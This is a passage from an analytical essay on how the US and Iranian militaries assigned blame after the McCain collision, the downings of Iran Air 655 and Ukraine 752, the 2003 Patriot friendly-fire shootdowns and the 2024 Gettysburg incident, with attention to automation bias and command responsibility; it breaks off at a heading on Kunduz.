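The Navy punished the crew in two rounds. In the first, the admiral in charge reprimanded or dismissed nine of the 16 sailors accused of wrongdoing but did not recommend a court-martial for anyone, according to ProPublica's *Navy Commander Tainted Investigation*. Sanchez and his second-in-command lost their posts, Bordeaux lost pay and rank, and Butler received a reprimand and a fine. Under pressure from Congress, the head of the Navy, Admiral John Richardson, then ordered a second review, which also covered the destroyer USS Fitzgerald. The Fitzgerald had collided with a container ship two months before the McCain's accident, killing seven of the destroyer's sailors.

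The second review was much harsher. The US Navy (2018) announced charges of dereliction of duty, hazarding a vessel and negligent homicide against the McCain's captain, and a charge of dereliction against a chief petty officer. The Navy had brought only a handful of courts-martial over the 12 fatal maritime accidents since 1969, none of which included a charge of negligent homicide.

Sanchez was not convicted of that charge. The US Navy's *Special and General Courts-Martial Results for May 2018* (2018) records that he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty contributing to the deaths of ten sailors, and that the judge sentenced him to a reprimand and the loss of $2,000 a month for three months. *Former McCain CO Sentenced at Court Martial for Fatal Collision* (Simkins, 2018) adds that prosecutors dropped the other two charges as part of the plea agreement and that Sanchez agreed to request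 retirement. His lawyer asked for a sentence reflecting his "small slice of responsibility".

Butler was not on the bridge when the ships collided. His case went to a summary court-martial, a lower court than those the Navy's published list covers. USNI News reported that he pleaded guilty to dereliction for failing to train the bridge crew adequately, and that the judge demoted him by one rank. ProPublica estimated that the demotion would cost him $200,000 in retirement pay, more than 30 times the captain's fine.

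Richardson also dismissed the commander of the 7th Fleet, which included both destroyers, and two of that officer's subordinates later lost their posts. Two other admirals announced that they would retire or resign. ProPublica called this the largest number of senior officers removed over accidents since the Second World War. Blame therefore reached well above the people at the controls, but it stayed among those who commanded ships and sailors. Miller and colleagues found no one responsible for developing or buying the touchscreen system who had faced any known consequences by the end of 2019. The Navy had even chosen Northrop Grumman to install the improved version.

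A Navy spokesman said that the system had not played a major role in the accident, and cited complacency and overconfidence among the crew. Yet the Navy had already decided, after surveys of sailors, to put physical throttles back on its destroyers, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who was in charge of buying ships, called the existing system "overly complex" and said that shipbuilders had a lot of say over bridge design because no Navy specification covered it. A Navy spokeswoman told Schogol, in *Navy Mechanical Throttles Destroyers*, that physical levers let anyone on the bridge see when the two propellers have different settings.

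The replacement was slow. *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan, 2023) describes sailors from the Fitzgerald practising on controls their ship was due to receive the following year. *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors Receive Ship Control* (Ell, 2025) reports that in 2025 a different destroyer became the first to receive new steering software developed and managed by the government.

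This partly fits Elish's account. The Navy defended the system in public while redesigning it, and the people who had chosen it kept out of trouble. But the Navy also charged the captain of the Fitzgerald with negligent homicide, and that ship did not have the new touchscreen system. So the Navy probably did not prosecute captains in 2018 to protect a particular machine.

A military judge in the Fitzgerald prosecutions later found that Richardson and his deputy had created the appearance of unlawful influence by saying publicly that the accused were at fault. USNI News' *Navy Set to Drop All Criminal Charges Against Fitzgerald CO, Junior Officer* (2019) reported that the Navy moved to drop the remaining charges and issue letters of censure instead. By then Sanchez and Butler had pleaded guilty.

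### Negligence and the captain's responsibility

One can accept all these facts and still deny that the McCain's crew were a moral crumple zone, because some of them were negligent. Sanchez's navigator, operations officer and second-in-command had all recommended bringing extra, specially qualified sailors to the bridge before the ship entered the strait. Sanchez refused so that the crew could have another hour of rest. The Navy concluded that a collision would have been unlikely if he had agreed. He then ordered an unrehearsed change of controls in heavy traffic. His distrust of the steering system counts against him, since a captain who expects trouble with the steering has more reason to call for help.

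Others failed in ways that had little to do with the touchscreen. Nobody sounded the warning signal or radioed nearby ships, although the captain's standing orders required a radio call if the ship lost steering. The officer in charge of the watch had missed the briefing on the passage. Butler had cleared the borrowed sailors for duty although they had not been properly trained, and he told the court that he could have done more.

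Naval tradition makes the objection stronger. The Navy's report on the collision calls a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship "absolute". On this view, a captain has authority over everyone aboard and so answers for what they do, even if the helmsman was confused or a screen was bad. In an organisation where many people contribute to every mistake, this rule gives at least one person with real power a strong reason to prevent mistakes. It also makes it less likely that a responsibility gap will leave nobody to answer for an accident.

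The same report says that no single person bears full responsibility for the collision. The two statements are compatible if absolute responsibility means a duty to answer for everything that happens aboard, rather than deserving all the blame for it. Similarly, Himmelreich's commander must answer for a drone's error without necessarily being at fault.

Command responsibility becomes unfair when a penalty that depends on personal fault is imposed without proof of that fault. Removing a captain after a fatal accident can be fair even if the captain did little wrong, because holding a command depends on superiors' confidence, and officers accept it on those terms. A criminal conviction is a finding that the person did wrong, so it requires proof of what they did, what they knew and what they could have done instead. Commander Justin Henderson, a lawyer for the Fitzgerald's captain, objected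 that the Navy treated captains as strictly liable (liable without fault) for every operational risk but never tested that idea in court.

The tradition also becomes unfair when one person's duty to answer excuses everyone else. It rests on the captain's authority over the ship, but Sanchez did not control everything that went wrong. He could have called more sailors to the bridge, but he could not redesign the screen or rewrite the manual, and officials above him had waived the requirement to carry a technician with specialist training in the system. If authority makes a captain answerable, the officials who controlled the screen, the manual and the waiver should answer for them in the same way.

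By these standards, Sanchez's removal was fair, and his conviction for dereliction probably was too, since he had rejected good advice on a matter within his power. The homicide charge is harder to defend, because much of the danger came from equipment and training that others had provided. Butler is the clearer example of blame concentration. He did neglect part of his job, but the Navy punished him twice for failing to train sailors on a system that it had barely trained him to use. The officials who sent the system to sea without adequate training or instructions faced no known penalty.

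## Two airliners shot down: Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International 752

The US Navy prosecuted the McCain's captain, but it had punished nobody after its cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. On 8 January 2020 a missile battery of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board, and an Iranian court later sentenced ten members of the armed forces. Each government said that an air-defence crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacker. Neither weapon used AI, and in both cases people decided to fire.

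### What Aegis displayed and what the crew reported

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar, displays them on screens and guides the ship's missiles. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Airlines shared the airport there with the Iranian air force. The flight lasted seven minutes. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes.

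The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Its transponder, a radio that answers radar signals with an identifying code, sent a single code of a type that both civilian and military aircraft use. But the ship's crew told their captain, Will Rogers III, that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them and gaining speed.

The F-14 report came from a reading on a small separate display. To question an aircraft's transponder, a sailor set a device to listen for replies from a particular area, and had to move that area by hand to follow the aircraft. The sailor in charge of identification left it set near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that the device could have picked up a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s from a military aircraft on the ground there. The sailor announced a possible F-14, and another crew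 member labeled the airliner an F-14 on the large screens that the officers watched.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. A petty officer whose console showed the airliner's altitude rising kept calling out that it was falling, and by the end he was yelling. Navy medical experts suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. Fogarty thought the petty officer might also have mixed up the figures for altitude and range. One supervisor later remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through only after the missiles had hit it and it was falling into the sea.

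Rogers had little chance of noticing the contradiction. The large screens could not show altitude, and his attention was on the gunboats. He relied on his air defence adviser, Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, who had the correct altitude available on his console but did not check it. Lustig told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Another officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning.

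He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He had told his superior he would attack at 20 miles, but he let the aircraft pass that point while his crew radioed warnings that nobody answered. The first report of a descent reached him only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. The frigate's captain judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship, and two of his crew recalled identifying it as a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. Their task was easier because the airliner was not heading towards them and they were not fighting gunboats, but their judgement shows that a crew could assess the aircraft correctly with the equipment of the time.

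### Whether Aegis mislabelled the airliner

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) gives a different explanation in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. She writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner with a fighter jet's icon, and that automation bias was a primary cause of the shooting. In her account, the crew deferred to the icon despite contrary evidence, such as a fighter being half the size of an airliner.

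Fogarty's evidence contradicts most of this. A crew member, not Aegis, applied the F-14 label. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, so the crew had no size measurement to ignore. The system's altitude and transponder data were correct, and the records of the Sides supported them. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Lustig's error was nearly the opposite of automation bias, since he trusted his colleagues over the machine.

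Crootof's explanation better fits the moment when the sailor who saw the F-14 code accepted a machine's output without checking that it came from the right aircraft. Once the label was on the large screens, an officer glancing up could also have mistaken a colleague's guess for an identification made by the system.

Aegis had correct data but was not well designed for this task. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the listening area follow the selected aircraft automatically. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, visited a mock-up and recommended further work on the displays so that a captain could separate crucial information from the rest. Both men also wrote that Aegis had worked as designed, but that is a low standard if the design left altitude off the large screens, where it would have exposed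 the mistake.

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported in 1988 that Navy leaders had feared the shooting would discredit Aegis, and that leaked findings instead blamed the people operating it. Blaming human error protected the system's reputation, which matches half of Elish's account of a moral crumple zone, but the crew did not lose their careers over it.

### Why nobody on the Vincennes was punished

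Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region as head of US Central Command, agreed that Rogers had acted correctly given what he knew. But he criticized Lustig for passing on the reports of a descent as fact when a quick look at his console would have shown they were wrong. Crist gave him a letter of censure, a mild administrative measure that was not formally a punishment.

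Crowe objected even to this letter. In comments printed with the US Department of Defense report, he argued that Lustig's performance was not culpable and that a letter intended as private advice could not serve its purpose amid so much publicity. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew the censure (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). In 1989 Rogers received the Legion of Merit, a high military honour, when he gave up command of the ship (Los Angeles Times, *Rogers Steps Down as Vincennes Skipper*). Lustig also received a medal, and The Washington Post (1990) noted that neither man's citation mentioned the airliner.

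Crowe and Crist disagreed about whether the crew's errors had mattered. Crist thought Lustig's last report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway. He argued that without the F-14 report, the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had the same duty to defend his ship.

If Crowe was right, the people who wrote the crew's standing instructions contributed more to the deaths than the petty officer who misreported the altitude. Those instructions told American ships to classify every aircraft coming from Iran as a presumed enemy until they learned otherwise, which is why the crew classified the airliner that way. Crist ordered a correction to the instructions after the shooting.

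Rogers's earlier decisions also deserved scrutiny. He had moved Lustig, his best air-defence officer, to a new position and left an inexperienced officer in the old one, which removed a second check on the reports. Crist did not think Rogers could have foreseen this. Rogers had also taken his ship into Iranian territorial waters during the fight with the gunboats. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the admiral who gave him permission to fire on the gunboats did not know he was in Iranian waters. Fogarty's report records the entry, but he found that Rogers had applied the right rules of engagement to both fights.

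The inquiry's leniency warrants caution. Fogarty was a senior member of Crist's staff, so the command was investigating itself. Crowe had also already misinformed the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had said that the airliner was diving outside its normal air corridor, when it was climbing inside it. He later argued that Iran was mainly responsible, because it had started the fight with its gunboats and let an airliner fly into it.

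The inquiry's findings do not establish a responsibility gap. Rogers has a strong excuse, because he had little time and the people he had to rely on misinformed him. Lustig's excuse is weaker, because the correct figure was within sight. A person can reasonably trust colleagues in battle and still be at fault for not checking a fact on which 290 lives depended, though the noise, the gunfire and the few seconds available make the fault small.

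### *Koohi v. United States*

Relatives of the dead sued the United States for negligently operating the ship. They also sued several companies involved in building Aegis, alleging design defects. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (Reinhardt, 1992) without deciding whether anyone had been negligent or whether the design was defective.

The government argued that courts should not judge a military operation. Judge Stephen Reinhardt disagreed, noting that the Supreme Court had once ordered the Navy to return fishing boats it had wrongly seized in wartime. But people can sue the federal government only where Congress has allowed it. One law allows many negligence claims, except those arising from the combat activities of the armed forces "during time of war". Reinhardt held that this exception covered undeclared wars, including the naval conflict with Iran.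 A second law, which permits suits over the Navy's ships, has no such exception, but he read one into it.

He gave three reasons why he thought Congress wanted this protection. First, the threat of lawsuits makes people cautious, and Congress did not want sailors to hesitate in battle. Second, war harms countless innocent people, so it would make little sense to compensate only the few who were victims of negligence. Third, few Americans would want to punish their own forces for harming people on the enemy's side while defending themselves. On this reasoning, the protection applies even when a crew fires carelessly, so long as it fires for a military purpose.

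The companies could not claim the government's immunity, but Reinhardt held that federal law overrode the relatives' claims against them. In his view, the combat exception means that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the armed forces direct authorised force. If the Navy owed the passengers no such duty, neither did the makers of its weapons.

The first half of the ruling is easier to defend than the second. A captain under attack may need protection from lawsuits to act quickly. An engineer who decides years earlier where to display altitude is under no such pressure, and the risk of liability might encourage a safer design. Reinhardt also applied a rule about the targets of military force to passengers whom nobody had meant to attack. He justified this partly by saying that the airliner had failed to communicate its civilian status. It had not answered the warnings,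 but its pilots were probably not listening to the emergency frequency, and Fogarty found that the Navy's warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

Diplomacy was the families' only remaining route to compensation. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims. According to EBSCO's account, the United States never officially acknowledged wrongdoing.

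### The missile battery near Tehran

Flight 752 took off a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. Iran expected retaliation but had not closed its airspace to airliners. The government denied for three days that its forces had shot the plane down, then admitted they had done so by mistake.

Iran's Civil Aviation Organization later published an explanation. The battery, a Tor short-range missile system mounted on a vehicle, had recently changed position, and its crew had not realigned it correctly with north. The directions it displayed were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner flying away from Tehran's airport appeared to be approaching the city. The crew tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message did not get through. They fired without the approval their procedures required, and fired a second missile about half a minute later. Amir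 Ali Hajizadeh, the general who led the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

If this account is accurate, the display was wrong, unlike the one on the Vincennes, but still because a person had set up the machine incorrectly. But the account comes from the state that fired the missiles. The Kyiv Independent's *Iran files UN court case against Ukraine, Canada, Sweden and UK* notes that Iran did not allow an independent investigation at the crash site. Some relatives of the victims doubt that the shooting was an accident.

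In April 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced the battery's commander to 13 years in prison and nine other people to between one and three years. The association of victims' families rejected the verdict, arguing that Iran was punishing junior men to protect the senior commanders who had run the country's air defences that night and kept the airspace open to airliners. A group representing the victims' countries called the trial a "sham". Hajizadeh had publicly accepted full responsibility in 2020 but kept his command.

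The families object that the battery commander's sentence took the place of an examination of other people's decisions, above all the decision to keep the airspace open. Their objection holds even if he was guilty. On Iran's account, he was responsible for a badly aligned weapon and fired without permission, so he may well have deserved punishment. But closing the airspace would have protected the passengers from every badly aligned battery in the area, and the people who could have closed it had hours to decide rather than seconds.

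### The international cases over Flight 752

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are pursuing two proceedings against Iran, according to *The Case Timeline*, a chronology on PS752 Justice's website, which campaigns for the victims. One is under the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty on crimes against civil aviation. The four states requested arbitration in December 2022, failed to agree with Iran on how to organise it, and then took the dispute to the International Court of Justice. Iran objected that the court could not hear the case, and the four states responded in May 2025.

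The other case began in January 2024 before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The four states allege that Iran broke the Chicago Convention's rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. Iran objected that the states had not properly tried to negotiate first, and that the United Kingdom had no standing without proof that British nationals were on board, according to Iran's application to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) (2025). The Council rejected both objections in March 2025. Iran appealed to the ICJ, which paused the ICAO case, and the four states filed their reply on 27 March 2026. More than six years after the shooting, both cases were still at the preliminary stage of settling who could hear them.

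Some families have won damages in a national court, which the relatives in *Koohi* could not do. TRENDS MENA reports that a Canadian court awarded more than $80 million in 2022 to the families of six victims, under a law that lets people sue states Canada lists as sponsors of terrorism. Iran has asked the ICJ to make Canada repeal the law, arguing that it violates Iran's immunity as a state.

The families' six-year campaign also changed the rules for investigating crashes. In 2026, the ICAO Council adopted an amendment on conflicts of interest in accident investigations. It takes effect in November 2028.

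### The machine or the politics

Differences between the machines do not explain why one crew went free and the other faced prison. The Vincennes crew had the correct altitude on their consoles and several minutes to check it. On Iran's account, the Tor crew had a false direction on their screen and perhaps ten seconds to check it. If blame depended mainly on what the machine showed and how long the crew had, the Americans would have received more of it.

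A better reason for treating the crews differently is that Rogers fired with his superior's agreement, while the Tor crew fired without permission. That could justify sentencing the battery commander, but it can't explain why the United States withdrew even a mild letter of censure, or why Iran left its senior commanders in place.

Each government investigated its own forces and had an interest in the outcome. The United States was fighting Iran when it shot down Flight 655, most of the dead were Iranian, and a finding of negligence would have helped Iran's claim for compensation. Iran faced street protests and pressure from four foreign governments over Flight 752. Convicting ten people let it say it had acted, without examining its leaders' choices. Politics therefore probably strongly influenced whether the operators were punished for their mistakes.

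It made less difference to people further up. Fogarty examined the admiral who had agreed to the attack and found that he had acted correctly. Nobody is known to have lost a post over the American instructions that treated every aircraft from Iran as a presumed enemy, the display that left out altitude, or Iran's open airspace. Blame concentration fairly describes the Iranian outcome. In the American case, nobody was blamed, although several people had made avoidable mistakes.

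The Navy prosecuted the McCain's captain after its own sailors died in peacetime, whereas Rogers killed foreigners during a battle, when Crowe thought captains needed more latitude. The battle or the victims' nationality may also have influenced how the two captains were treated, but these cases alone cannot show which mattered more. American crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 and 2024 provide a better test, because they were also in combat but endangered people on their own side.

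## Friendly aircraft shot down: Patriot batteries in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which used the same family of combat system as the Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members survived. Technical faults contributed to the losses in both years, but the inquiries drew very different conclusions about the people who fired.

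### How an air-defence system classifies a track

An air-defence radar detects a moving object many times, and a computer combines the detections into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, height, speed and direction. The computer then compares the track with stored descriptions of possible threats. For example, a ballistic missile falls steeply and fast, while an anti-radiation missile flies towards the radar by homing in on its transmissions. Patriot's computers show the results to the crew as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explains.

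The system also uses identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment to query the object's transponder for a code. A correct answer shows that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer proves very little, because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly jet with a broken transponder will reply. Patriot nevertheless counted the lack of an answer as one sign of a hostile missile.

The computer may change its classification of an object when the object turns or levels out, but a crew that waits for this could die if the object really is a missile. At night the crew also cannot see the object, so they can reject the classification only with information from elsewhere, such as another unit's radar or a headquarters that knows which aircraft are due back.

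### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the Tornado displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's transponder, got no answer and fired. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide.

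The British board of inquiry found that Patriot's computer had applied its criteria correctly, but that the criteria were too broad. They were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the descending Tornado met the criteria. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that the crew would probably have seen the classification change if they had held their fire, because the Tornado's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not focus on spotting false alarms.

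The crew also had little outside help. Their battery had gone into action before its communications equipment arrived from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a transponder signal.

A power failure in the Tornado's IFF equipment probably caused that silence. Ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, so it could check only the encrypted Mode 4. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a transponder without power would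 not have answered in either mode.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, as he flew his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The physicist Theodore Postol told the Los Angeles Times that there was no reason ever to fire at an airplane, since the Iraqi air force was grounded (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*). But a crew following that rule could still have fired, because their screens showed a missile.

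The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined both shootdowns and attributed much of the problem to the large number of friendly flights. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 times, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At that scale, even a tiny error rate is dangerous. A system that makes a dangerous mistake once in every 500,000 observations will make about four in two million.

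The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for this war. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". The Army had taught its crews to trust the machine, then sent them to a war in which almost everything in the sky was friendly. Its training had therefore contributed to automation bias, which is usually described as a human weakness that training should correct.

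### Who answered for the Patriot shootdowns

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Its investigators found no negligence. The British board also accepted that the crew had followed the rules, but it criticised the rules for failing to protect friendly aircraft. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

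Clearing the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was reasonable. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, they had a false classification on the screen and little means of checking it. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but they could not have known that, and their instructors had told them not to wait.

Some people may still have deserved blame. Someone chose the worldwide criteria, and someone sent the battery into action without its communications equipment. Both choices might have had good reasons, such as uncertainty about Iraq's weapons or an urgent need to protect ground troops. The neglect of IFF is harder to excuse. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq and that this was "not exactly a surprise" after many training exercises. The Board remained puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix the problem. Officials who left a known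 fault in equipment meant to prevent friendly fire could foresee that somebody might die. That fault may not have caused the Tornado's loss, however, since the British inquiry suspected a power failure in that aircraft.

No penalty has come to light for any official, for Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, or for the crew that killed White. The Defense Science Board was asked to find lessons for Patriot and its planned successor, so it did not investigate who was to blame. It called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" and recommended upgrading the system and giving operators more control. The U.S. Army expressed regret in December 2004 and listed changes to hardware, software and tactics. These changes may well have saved lives, but the Army treated the faults as engineering problems, and nobody had to explain publicly why the known faults had lasted so long.

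### The night of the Gettysburg shootdown

The Gettysburg handled air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts, a strike group fighting the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, American aircraft attacked targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the strike group then reassigned some of the attacking jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

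As the jets flew back to the carrier, the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, its IFF equipment was malfunctioning, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over in the combat information center, the room from which the crew directs combat, and did not know about the IFF fault. The team thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and when the jets appeared on its screens as "unknown", it mistook them for cruise missiles.

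The Gettysburg fired two missiles about a minute apart. The first F/A-18's crew ejected just before the missile reached them. The second crew tried to outrun the other missile, which passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a radio circuit, but the officer on watch for the strike group did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

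Aegis therefore contributed less to the error than Patriot had in 2003. Patriot displayed a friendly aircraft to its crew as a missile. On the Gettysburg, the equipment failed to mark the jets as friendly, but it was the crew who mistook them for threats.

### What the Navy concluded about the captain

The IFF fault predated the shootdown and affected other ships. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that investigators described several kinds of IFF failure, which multiple crew members had noticed, and repeated losses of Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Sailors had not properly reported these failures up the chain of command. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. After the shootdown, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies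 in Aegis.

The investigators still blamed the captain more than anyone else. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They judged it wrong given all the information available to him. They accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor grasp of the situation, but they held that he could have understood and reduced both the equipment problems and the crew's lack of skill. These problems therefore counted against him, much as Sanchez's distrust of the McCain's steering system counts against Sanchez.

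The argument is sound up to a point. A captain who knows, or should know, that his ship often fails to recognise friendly aircraft has a reason to demand other evidence before he fires. If his crew did not report the fault, he is partly responsible for that too, because he commands them. The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* notes that crews in the Red Sea could have only seconds to respond to a Houthi missile, but the investigators concluded that sailors across the strike group had enough time and information to prevent the mistake.

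But Hodges could not have rewritten the Aegis software, and he did not decide how long his crew trained with the carrier. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. The Gettysburg operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and its crew took no part in planning that night's attack.

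The investigators also looked above the captain and found that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown, and that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. That is a lot to expect of the admiral if the shots were only a minute apart. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the risk that had built up in the strike group, including the state of its equipment.

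The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), was narrower. It lists too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" from the cruiser's crew (they did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough) and a lack of cohesion in the strike group, but does not mention the IFF or Link 16 faults. Navy officers did discuss the software with reporters, but praised the contractors for correcting it quickly. Nobody is known to have asked those contractors, or the officials who accepted their work, why the fault had reached the fleet. This fits Elish's argument that blaming operators protects a technology's reputation, although the Navy paid for the repairs and did not hide them.

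### The missing record of punishment

Officials told Military.com that Hodges was leaving command of the Gettysburg in January 2025 on schedule and under regular circumstances (*Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over*, 2025). He had held the post for almost two years, a standard tour. Some news reports say the Navy "relieved" him, which sounds like a dismissal, but in the Navy every new captain relieves the last one. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) uses the word in this sense and does not mention the shootdown.

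Hodges may have been punished privately. A senior officer said that the Navy had taken "accountability actions" against all the operators involved, but refused to publish them, and the Navy removed the names and any punishments from the report. The public cannot tell whether Hodges received a career-ending reprimand or a mild verbal one, so it cannot compare his treatment with the admiral's. The investigators found that accounts of the shootdown had reached social media because the aircrew were upset at an apparent "lack of accountability".

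In February 2025 the Truman, the carrier in the same strike group, collided with a merchant ship near Port Said in Egypt. Nobody was seriously hurt, but within about a week the Navy publicly removed the carrier's captain, citing a loss of confidence. The captain of the Gettysburg, who had destroyed one jet and nearly killed four people, left at the normal time. The collision may have been the plainer failure, since investigators found that the Truman's captain had "abdicated his responsibility" for safe navigation. But the difference also fits a pattern across the American cases. The Navy prosecuted the McCain's captain after a peacetime accident, while the officers who shot down Iranian, British or American aircraft in combat faced no known criminal charge. Combat therefore seems to explain the leniency shown to the Vincennes crew at least as well as the victims' nationality does.

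Technical faults reduced the blame on people much more in 2003 than in 2024, even though the Patriot crews killed three people and the Gettysburg's crew killed nobody. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules and was cut off from other sources of information, whereas the Gettysburg's sailors had skipped required steps and had evidence that the jets were friendly. Rank probably also mattered, because a ship's captain has some power over maintenance and training that a missile crew lacks. No one responsible for the faulty equipment is known to have been penalized in either case.

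More aircraft have been lost to friendly fire in the war between the United States and Iran that began in 2026, but no public findings allow a similar comparison. In March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, and U.S. Central Command announced an investigation into the cause in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). An American F-16 went down on 4 December after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. Two days later, Toropin (2026) reported in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the inquiry was still under way.

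## Two American strikes in Afghanistan: Kunduz and Kabul

Two American crews in Afghanistan watched their targets before they fired, and had longer to decide than air-defence crews, who often have seconds or minutes to react to a possible attack. On 3 October 2015 an Air Force gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), killing at least 42 people. On 29 August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People chose the target in both cases, so the inquiries show how the US military treats mistaken strikes when none of the blame can fall on targeting software.

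### How the gunship came to fire on the hospital

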